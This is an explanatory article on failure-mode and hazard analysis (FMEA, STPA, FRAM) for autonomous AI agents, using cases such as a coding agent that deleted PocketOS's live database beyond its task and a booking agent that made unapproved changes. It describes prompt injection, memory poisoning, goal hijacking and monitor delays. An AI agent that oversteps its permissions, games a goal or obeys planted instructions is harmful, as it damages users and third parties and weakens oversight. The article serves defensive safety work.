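# Worst-case and failure-mode analysis in the design of autonomous AI agents

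## What an agent can do and what limits it

Worst-case and failure-mode analysis of AI agents is the study of how an agent could fail and how much harm a failure could do, carried out before the agent goes into use. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on the world, such as tools for editing files, sending email, moving money or booking a table. Most of the methods are older than AI agents. They come from safety engineering, which deals with accidents in machines and in the organisations that run them, and from software security, which deals with people who break into computer systems.

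Programmers were the first to use agents heavily. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions it sampled in late 2025 and early 2026. Consumer uses have followed. At the end of November, Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reported that British restaurants were struggling with automated reservation requests, just as Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in Britain.

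### The agent loop

Agents of all these kinds run on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a short example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, holds its credentials and applies its permissions. In the example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request.

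The model receives this text and returns more text, in this case a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a command that prints the contents of README.md. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which can use the file's contents in its next request. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool call, here a report that the diagram is done. When the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, a new round starts with all the earlier text still in the prompt.

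The model in an agent "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. It outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it, and other code runs the tool. The model also retains no memory between calls, so the software has to store the conversation and send it again each time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*.

Every action an agent takes has to pass through ordinary software before it affects anything. This matters for safety because the software can refuse actions by the same rule every time, whereas a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Codex, for example, confines commands to a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and the network. A note in the prompt tells the model which folders are writable, but the software enforces the limits. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool.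 Bolin notes that tools the user plugs in from elsewhere run outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

### What gives an agent its power

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, assigns a category and files the claim through the company's system, which flags a hotel charge that exceeds the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

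The damage such an agent could do depends first on its tools. Without a connection to the expense software, it could read a receipt but not file it. Its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that the harness presents on its behalf, determine whose records it can reach. With an administrator's key, it might use the same filing tool to alter claims across the whole firm. Network access determines where it can send data and whose text it can read. Memory, which the harness saves from one task and supplies to the next, can carry a mistake or a planted instruction into much later tasks. In a 2025 catalogue of agent failures, Microsoft singled out corrupted memory as particularly insidious.

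Some agents can also start other agents and hand them part of the work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that operators may lose sight of these sub-agents and of long chains of delegation. The guidance also warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. For example, an agent that can both read a shared drive and send email can email the drive's contents to a stranger, even though each tool is unremarkable on its own.

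### What holds it back

Designers can limit an agent in several ways, which act at different points in the loop. The table shows how they apply to the expenses agent.

| Limit | Example | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model tends to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous | In the model |
| Instructions | The prompt tells the model to flag any item over a hundred dollars | In text that the model reads |
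| Permissions | The harness rejects any call to a tool that the user has blocked | In software outside the model |
| Isolation | The agent runs in a sandbox with no route to the payroll files | In software outside the model |
| Monitoring | A program or a person watches the tool calls and raises an alarm | Outside the model, during or after the action |
| Human approval | The employee reads the claim and confirms it | With a person, before the action |
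| Ability to undo | Finance staff withdraw a mistaken claim before payment | With people or software, after the action |

Training and instructions change what an agent tends to do, while permissions and isolation change what it can do. Some rules can be implemented either way, such as one Anthropic mentions against submitting expenses without the user's confirmation. If the rule is only written in the prompt, it holds only as long as the model follows it. The harness can enforce the rule whatever the model outputs, by withholding the submission until the user clicks a button. Anthropic's products let users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can be allowed to read a calendar freely but required to ask before it sends an invitation.

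Most agents seem to have some limit of this sort. In its study of agent use, Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are estimates, because Claude did the classifying and the researchers could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons. "Involved in some way" is also a broad category that would include a person who approves everything without reading it.

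### Prompt injection

The harness puts the results of tool calls into the same prompt as the user's request. This exposes agents to prompt injection, an attack named in 2022, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a mild case. A user asks an agent to find apartments that meet certain criteria, but someone has hidden a message in one of the listings telling any AI that reads it to pick that apartment whatever the user prefers. The agent recommends it, so the user gets worse advice, though no data leaks and no money is transferred.

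A human reader would recognise the message as a trick by the advertiser, but the model receives everything as one continuous text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything that came before. Security engineers would normally want a trust boundary there, a line that data must not cross without a check. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed with queries that keep outside data in a separate slot, where the database cannot run it as a command.

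David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent cure for prompt injection. Developers label the parts of a prompt and train models to respect the rankings. Codex, for instance, gives each part a role that indicates how much weight it should carry. This makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. David C therefore advises treating prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains once all safeguards are in place, and designing for the case where an attack succeeds. A successful attack could do as much damage as if the attacker controlled the agent's tools directly.

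### Accidents and attacks

Agents also do harm with no attacker involved. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report of an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The Directorate calls this behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that achieves the stated goal but defeats the intention behind it.

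An agent can cause harm by accident or because someone deliberately attacks it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the causes slightly differently, into the user, the model and the outside attacker. The user category covers carelessness as well as malice, since people sometimes order a destructive command that they do not understand. Anthropic also observes that better models are not necessarily less risky. They misread situations and make obvious errors less often than weaker models, but they are better at finding ways around restrictions and at finding harmful actions that nobody thought to restrict.

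Engineers have traditionally used "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. Microsoft's catalogue instead distinguishes them by effect. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that secrets leak, records become unreliable or the service stops. A safety failure often harms users or society, for example when a system gives some people worse service than others without being instructed to. The gym incident was arguably both by that test, because the booking records lost their integrity and a customer lost a place, although there was no attack. It is safer to consider cause and effect separately than to use one label for both.

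### Severity, likelihood, reversibility and blast radius

Severity is how bad an outcome would be. An agent that books a table for the wrong evening spoils a dinner, while one that pays a large invoice into the wrong account may leave a firm unable to pay its staff. In Anthropic's study, Claude scored tool calls from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could do substantial harm). Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 1.7, fixing live web applications 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4.

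Likelihood is how often an outcome can be expected. The expenses agent may misread a blurred receipt every week and almost never erase a folder of claims, but even a rare error becomes likely over enough actions. If an error has probability *p* at each action, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a particular error, has a 63% chance of making that error at least once. Attackers raise the risk above what the formula gives, because anyone who finds a wording that triggers the error can send it again.

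Reversibility is whether someone can restore what an action changed, and with how much effort or expense. A user can delete an agent's draft email but cannot unsend one that a customer has read. A lost database, like the one a coding agent deleted at the software company PocketOS, is recoverable only if a usable copy survives. Anthropic judged just 0.8% of tool calls irreversible, but in a sample of nearly a million calls that is about 8,000. The study looked at each call separately, so it could not detect harm that builds up over several individually harmless steps.

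Blast radius is everything that a single action or a compromised component could damage. An email assistant that can write only to its user's inbox has a small one. If it can write to any inbox, which the Australian Signals Directorate gives as an example of an overly broad permission, a mistake can affect the whole firm. Blast radius depends on access, not on the likelihood of failure, so one can rise while the other falls. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, while the possible damage has grown. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but its developers now give that access routinely.

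### Why agents need this more than chatbots

Staufer, Feng and colleagues point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that a chatbot mostly does harm through a person who acts on its answer, whereas an agent can do harm directly. Someone who copies faulty code from a chat window can read it first. The index includes only systems that can make at least three tool calls on their own and have write access to a computer, so they do much of their work before anyone has a chance to check it.

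Speed further limits human oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that agents can outpace the people who monitor them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the typical stretch of unattended work lasted only about 45 seconds at the start of 2026. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes a few months before.

Agents also act with someone else's authority. The same guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches on a company's machines and has broad power to change files. A malicious employee with no special privileges asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, which security staff would check for signs of an intrusion. The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges carries out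 the request of someone who lacks them. The audit trail may then look normal, since every entry shows a trusted agent using its legitimate access.

People who never chose to use an agent can bear the consequences, as the gym's other customer did. So before deployment, an agent's designers need to establish how it can fail, who might make it fail, how bad the result could get and what would stop it. They also need to decide who else to tell.

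## Failure modes: listing how each part can go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the oldest systematic ways to find out how a system can fail. Engineers go through the system part by part, list each way a part could fail, and work out what would follow. The US armed forces published a procedure for it in November 1949. NASA contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and the agency applied it to the Apollo programme. Ford brought it into car manufacturing in the 1970s after the trouble with its Pinto, and hospitals, food companies and software makers now use it too.

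### How the analysis works

An FMEA starts with a list of parts and their functions. Engineers then list the failure modes for each function. A part may fail to work when needed, work at the wrong moment, work only some of the time, or produce the wrong output. Next they trace the effects of each failure from the part up to the whole system. If a rubber seal in an aircraft's brakes leaks, for example, pressure drops in the main brake hose, the left wheel stops braking and the aircraft may drift sideways on the runway. The engineers also record what could cause the leak, how the crew would learn of it and what design change would help, such as adding a second, independent hydraulic channel.

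By convention, engineers consider each failure on its own and assume that everything else works. This keeps the job manageable. A system with 20 failure modes needs 20 rows in the worksheet, but it has 190 possible pairs of failures and 1,140 groups of three.

No team can fix everything at once, so many teams rank the rows by a risk priority number. They score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often they expect it) and for detection, and multiply the three scores:

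risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A higher detection score means worse detection: 1 means that existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means that they will not catch it at all. The product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores lies between 1 and 1,000. The team starts with the highest-scoring failures, changes the design and scores those failures again.

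### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held the live data.

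Accounts conflict on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it found a key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Crane says it used a Railway API token, which lets a program give commands to Railway's systems, and that it found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also describes an API token from an unrelated file. The AWS version is almost certainly a mistake, because Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token was Railway's.

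PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web addresses, but the token gave full access to the account. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict such tokens. According to Abdelwahab, tokens with narrower access existed, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced one with too much access.

Crane thought the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced this on 27 April, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster copies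 at another site.

An FMEA of this set-up might have contained the rows below. The scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) are illustrative.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored token | Allows far more than its purpose requires | Any program that finds it can delete live data | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Railway's deletion command | Acts at once, with no confirmation or undo | One mistaken request destroys a database | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
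| Backups | Disappear along with the original | PocketOS cannot restore recent bookings | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| Command tool | Leaves stray files in the test copy | Developers lose time clearing up | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| Model | Deletes the live database by mistake | Rental firms lose their bookings | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

Based on these scores, the team would start by replacing the token with one that has access to less. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) addressed the deletion command by announcing that deletions through the API would become final only after 48 hours, as they already did in the company's dashboard. Having time to undo a mistake might lower the severity in that row from 9 to 4, which would reduce its number from 243 to 108.

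Writing the row on the deletion command required little foresight. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, quoting the company's documentation. The problem with the token was harder to foresee because PocketOS knew where the token was but not what it could do, and Railway, which knew what such tokens could do, couldn't see the files on a customer's machine.

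The cause of the model's mistake is also hard to establish. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken the rules it was given. Live Science cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. The "confession" is therefore weak evidence of what led to the deletion. It does show that written rules against destructive commands failed to prevent one. Crane counts two failed safeguards, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. Both depended on the model following written instructions, so a single lapse was enough to defeat both.

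### Where the arithmetic misleads

The bottom two rows of the table are in the wrong order. The deletion of the live database scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 and the stray files score 3 × 5 × 5 = 75, so a team that followed the numbers would clean up the test copy before protecting the live database. The scores are ranks, like places in a race. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. A small change in one score can also reverse the order. If one analyst gave the deletion a 4 for detection instead of a 3, its total would rise to 80, above the stray files.

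The detection score also depends on what counts as detection. For an agent that can do irreversible damage in seconds, it is more useful to count only catching the failure before it does damage. The score should then be 10 and the total 200, because the deletion had finished long before Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, even though that alert came within ten minutes. A 3 seems fair if detection means that staff would soon notice a missing database.

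The car industry has largely responded by no longer multiplying the scores. In 2019 its American and German trade bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority". Engineers still give three scores, but a table converts each combination into a high, medium or low priority, giving the most weight to severity. Ford, General Motors, Volkswagen and BMW are among the companies that accept the handbook. An older alternative is a matrix of severity against probability. In one typical version, a remote chance of catastrophe counts as a high risk and an occasional minor fault as a moderate one.

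### Finding the numbers for an agent

Whichever formula designers use, they still need scores to put into it. Hardware engineers can often look up how parts fail. In one published collection, for example, 55% of relay failures are failures to trip, 26% are false trips and 19% are short circuits. Designers of agents have no comparable tables, and a new model can make last year's experience out of date.

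In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source agent projects, examined 385 of them by hand, and found 34 types of software fault. The most common root causes were data that lacked the structure another part of the software required (28.0% of cases) and changes in outside software that the agent relied on (21.9%). Of 145 developers surveyed, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had met. The fault types are useful as rows in a worksheet, but the study is a poor source of occurrence scores because it counts reported bugs, not failures per task, and only 37 of the 385 came from finished applications.

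Evidence suggests that designers should be pessimistic about detecting failures. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) sort agent failures into ten modes, such as repeating a step for no reason, stopping too early or choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning. They also tested how well AI can diagnose failed runs. The best model they tried on its own, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15% of the time. Their tool AgentScope, which first turns the record of a run into a graph of linked steps, did better. It found the step where things went wrong in up to 77.78% of runs from automatically generated agent systems, but in no more than 34.48% of runs from hand-built ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the test was easier than live detection in one respect because every run was known to have failed.

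A designer can also record how a failure would show up, which is more useful than a score alone. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version of FMEA called AI-FMEA, which links each failure mode to its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could prevent or contain it. Engineers can then build an alarm for a signal such as a request to delete a volume that a live service is using. AI-FMEA also covers weaknesses in the organisation, such as staff who trust automated output too readily or do not know whom to tell about a problem.

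### Microsoft's list of agent failures

Designers can start from an existing list. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published the catalogue mentioned earlier, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues describe it as the result of an FMEA of present and expected agent systems. They interviewed outside developers of agents, consulted teams across Microsoft, and reviewed existing systems by reading code, studying threat models and deliberately provoking failures. Because agents vary so much in design, the team organised the search around common abilities instead of parts: acting autonomously, observing the environment, changing it, remembering, and working with other agents.

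The result was a grid of 27 failure modes, classified in two ways. Each is a safety or a security failure, depending on the kind of harm. Each is also either novel, meaning it occurs only in agents, or existing, meaning it also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 modes, such as an agent that puts its goal ahead of people's safety | 6 modes, such as a malicious agent that takes the name of a trusted one |
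| Existing | 7 modes, such as misread instructions | 10 modes, such as prompt injection and incorrect permissions |

Bryan and colleagues illustrate the modes with short scenarios, one of which resembles the PocketOS deletion that happened a year later. In that scenario, an agent that adds new entries to a database is running out of storage, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room. In another, an attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and instructs them all to vote the same way. In a scenario where the harm is slower, a firm hands its financial records to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody at the firm knows how to produce the accounts any more.

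The catalogue has no severity, occurrence or detection scores. The effects of a failure depend on the design and setting of each system, so a company that uses the catalogue has to do the scoring itself.

### What a year of testing changed

The 2025 edition was largely a forecast. By June 2026 Microsoft had spent a year attacking agents in actual use, and its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven modes. Agents had also spread quickly. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, came out in January 2026. Soon afterwards a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and 336 malicious add-ons turned up in its marketplace.

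Several of the new modes concern what an agent takes in from outside. In a supply chain compromise, an attacker hides instructions in a component the agent uses, such as a prompt template or a tool description. The instructions are in ordinary language and no program code changes, so a scan for malicious code may find nothing. Plugin abuse exploits the standard ways of connecting agents to tools, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For example, a malicious tool server can override the behaviour of trusted ones. Visual attacks target agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker might use text too small for a person to read, or place a button outside the visible part of the window.

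Other attacks steer an agent without taking it over. In goal hijacking, the attacker's instructions look like part of the job but lead the agent towards a different goal. In session context contamination, the attacker introduces material early in a long session that biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong. In inter-agent trust escalation, a compromised agent claims permissions it does not have, and the agent coordinating the work accepts the claim without checking. The seventh mode is capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals details of how it was built.

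The testing confirmed some of the main predictions. Prompt injection was the most reliable way into a system, and the testers often combined it with memory poisoning, which plants an instruction in the agent's memory for later sessions. They exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. The 2025 grid listed all three as existing modes. A designer with little time would therefore do well to start with these three and leave the more exotic attacks on groups of agents until later.

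One surprise was session context contamination, which was highly effective. Detecting it requires analysing behaviour across a whole session, which most systems could not do. Microsoft also says the year's work proved some of its predictions wrong, but its announcement does not identify them. The announcement describes frequency only in words such as "high" and "very high". Testers also look for attacks that succeed, so their results are better evidence of which failures are possible than of how often users will meet them.

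### Failures in groups of agents

Groups of agents can also fail without an attacker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) study systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, their report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six failure modes.

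The most obvious failure mode is a cascade of errors. In one example, a manufacturer uses four agents to run its supply chain. The forecasting agent handles difficult market data well but misreads a bar chart, taking 10.5K units for 105K. The purchasing agent calculates the materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for rush delivery, and the production agent then receives the same inflated figure. The later agents do their own jobs correctly but use the wrong number, because each agent tends to accept what the previous one supplies. A person might have questioned a tenfold jump.

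Communication between agents can fail too. One agent may misinterpret another's message or leave out something important, or two agents may reply to each other in a loop and never finish the task. Reid and colleagues call a related failure deficient theory of mind, in which an agent acts on a wrong assumption about what another agent knows or is trying to do. For instance, it might omit a delivery date because it assumes the other agent already has it.

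Two more failure modes undermine the idea that agents can check each other. Monoculture collapse happens when agents built on similar models fail on the same input. Suppose three agents review an invoice and each misses a certain kind of error one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand (0.1³). If they share a model with the same blind spot, all three may miss it one time in ten, no better than a single reviewer. Conformity bias makes this worse, because agents that see each other's answers tend to reinforce a mistake instead of challenging it. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that voting among several agents can correct individual errors, but that benefit depends on the agents making different mistakes.

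In the last of the six, mixed motives, each agent pursues a sensible goal without making a mistake, but together they produce a bad result. A sales agent might promise fast delivery to win orders while a logistics agent chooses slow shipping to save money. Both could meet their targets while customers wait longer than promised.

### Harm between the parts

These failures show the main limitation of FMEA, which is that it examines one part at a time and assumes everything else works. This is a good way to find a leaking seal or an unrestricted token, but it often misses harm that arises from how the parts interact. A worksheet for the supply chain would probably have a row for a misread chart, but it would be less likely to have one for a purchasing agent that correctly orders materials based on a wrong forecast, because that agent has not failed.

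Real agent software shows the same difficulty on a small scale. Shah and colleagues found recurring patterns in which a fault in one component showed up as a symptom in another. For example, failed login requests were strongly associated with fragile code for renewing expired tokens. Their method finds faults and symptoms that occur together but cannot prove that one caused the other. They also found that weak error handling and sparse logs often hide a fault's origin, so an engineer may inspect the component that shows the symptom and find nothing wrong with it.

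Much of the PocketOS system was also working as designed. The token identified a legitimate account, Railway's API carried out an authorised request, and Cursor's command tool ran the command the model requested. The model's guess was a failure, but it could destroy the database only because of how the other parts were connected. An engineer who tested the token, the API and the command tool separately could have passed all three.

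## Hazards: how harm can arise when nothing is broken

Engineers knew about accidents of this kind long before AI agents existed. On NASA's Mars Polar Lander, software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, which was normal, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface of Mars. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) points out that the software worked as designed and that its behaviour matched none of the component failures engineers had defined for it.

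### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of secrets. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are at their worst. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a nuclear power plant. The loss is the death of people in a nearby city, and the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Nobody dies if the wind carries the material away from the city, but engineers cannot control the wind, so they concentrate on preventing the release.

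A hazard belongs to the whole system, unlike a failure mode, which belongs to one part. Brake failure is a failure mode, and the matching hazard is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. This can happen because the brakes fail or because working brakes receive the command too late. Leveson and Thomas warn that people trained in older methods sometimes list failures when they mean to list hazards.

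At PocketOS, one failure mode was that the model might delete the live database by mistake. The hazard was that a single command could destroy live data before anyone could step in. That hazard existed before the agent made its guess, when nothing had yet gone wrong.

An unsafe control action is a command that causes a hazard because it is given, not given, given at the wrong time, or continued for too long or too short a time. Whether a command is unsafe depends on the circumstances. For example, shutting off the lander's engines would have been safe only after touchdown.

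### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding hazards and the commands that cause them. It treats safety as keeping a system within limits, and a broken part is only one way that control can fail.

Analysts first agree on the losses and list the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than about seven to ten hazards, because a longer list makes it harder to notice what is missing. They then restate each hazard as a constraint. For example, the hazard that aircraft fly too close together becomes the constraint that they must keep a minimum distance apart. A further constraint specifies what must happen if they come too close anyway.

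The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. Each controller has a process model, its picture of the state of whatever it controls. In the lander's process model, the spacecraft was on the ground. The diagram shows which commands are possible, whether or not anyone obeys them. Drawing it can by itself expose a flaw, such as a controller that never receives the feedback it needs.

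Next, the analysts consider how each command could lead to harm if it is withheld, given, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain how each of these unsafe cases could arise. For example, staff might fail to halt a misbehaving agent because they misjudged a correct warning or because the warning came late. They might also make the right decision but send the stop command to the wrong copy of the agent, or stop the right copy while another program it had started keeps running.

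The lists of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 commands. Asking four questions about each command can produce 80 unsafe control actions, and considering four kinds of scenario for each action can produce 320 loss scenarios.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

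Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent that a developer of advanced AI uses on its own software. The developer is a generic company based on regulations, research and material published by real companies. They assumed it already had sensible safeguards, including sandboxes for some agents, automated monitoring and human review of code. They also applied FRAM, a method described below, and used a third method to find gaps in companies' published safety frameworks.

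One analysis lists six possible losses and concentrates on two of them, the theft of proprietary information and the loss of human control over a company's infrastructure or codebase. Its main concern is loss of control, which it defines as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This loss can develop gradually, without any single dramatic event.

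One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. A monitor designed for last year's model might work perfectly and still be inadequate for this year's. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards must match the model at all times. If they do not, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what the model did and repair the damage before restarting it.

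The control structure has three controllers above the codebase: the safety and security staff, a software engineer and the agent. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The safety and security staff can also stop it, or replace its output with a more trusted model's. The agent acts on the codebase by writing code and running commands, so it is a controller that others also control.

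The table shows how the safety staff's stop command could be unsafe.

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if they do not give it? | The agent goes on producing harmful output |
| What if they give it? | They stop an agent that is working normally |
| What if the timing is wrong? | They stop the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| What if it lasts too long or too briefly? | None listed |

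Stopping an agent that is working correctly can cause harm if it interrupts a job after the agent has removed something and before it has put the replacement in place. A false alarm can also make people less willing to give or obey the next stop command.

Carlucci and colleagues give most attention to stop commands that come too late, which can happen even when the command itself works. Staff may recognise the danger but have to wait too long for approval. Feedback may sit in a queue or get lost before it reaches them, or the warning may be buried among routine messages. Automated systems may also have picked up the harmful code before the stop command arrives.

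The companies' own descriptions suggest that such delays are realistic. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitoring of internal coding agents took about 30 minutes to review an interaction after it ended. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a two-hour session, the review would come about two and a half hours later, far longer than the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took.

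A faster stop button would not fix this, because the staff would still learn of the problem too late. Carlucci and colleagues consider a related hazard, in which the agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. They derive a more useful requirement from it, that the system must then slow the agent down or hold back its output until the checks catch up. Railway's 48-hour wait before a deletion becomes final works similarly.

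### How ordinary variation erodes safeguards

STPA works well for finding design flaws, but a good design can also get worse with use, so Carlucci and colleagues added the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel devised FRAM to study how normal variations in people's work can combine to cause harm.

A FRAM model consists of activities instead of controllers. Analysts describe each activity by up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it, and its timing. Two activities are coupled when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other, so rushing one activity can affect others. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) gives an AI example in which a plausible but wrong output passes through review, publication and a decision, even though each step works as intended.

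In the coding-agent model, a developer sets tasks, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests determine what enters the codebase, and a monitor examines the agent's sessions. Two background activities supply the computing infrastructure and the company's policies. The decision to accept code depends on the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the review policy and the monitor's risk score. But the monitor examines each session only after it ends, so its score may arrive when the code is already in use.

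Carlucci and colleagues looked for combinations in which everyone's work stays within an acceptable range and the result is still dangerous. They found four.

In correlated drift, the safeguards weaken together. Over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but staff make them all under the same pressures, such as wanting to work faster and being tired of false alarms. If three independent checks each go from missing 10% of bad changes to missing 20%, eight times as many bad changes get past all three.

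A company can create a similar mismatch overnight by replacing the model, because its staff tuned the monitor to the old model and the new one behaves differently. The danger is greatest if employees get the new model before the company has finished testing it or updating the monitor.

The agent's own code can also become the standard that people and programs use to evaluate its later work. Before each task, the agent reads the existing codebase, which contains more and more of its own earlier code. Tests and documentation increasingly reflect its choices too. For example, if it habitually leaves out a certain security check, the tests may eventually be written to accept code without it.

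The remaining pattern concerns code review. The agent submits its changes with an explanation, which the reviewer reads before or alongside the code. This encourages the reviewer to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time is susceptible. They have no data on how strong the effect is, but a company could measure it cheaply by hiding the explanation from some reviewers until they have assessed the code.

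Drift and model replacement both lead to safeguards that no longer match the model, which is the hazard from the STPA analysis. FRAM adds to that analysis by explaining how a company that started with adequate safeguards could develop this mismatch. It also suggests what to measure, such as the number and age of permission exceptions and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

### What the 2025 papers added

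Two earlier papers applied STPA to advanced AI. One, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), examined an internal research agent that might try to send a company's secret code to outsiders. The analysis started from a published safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

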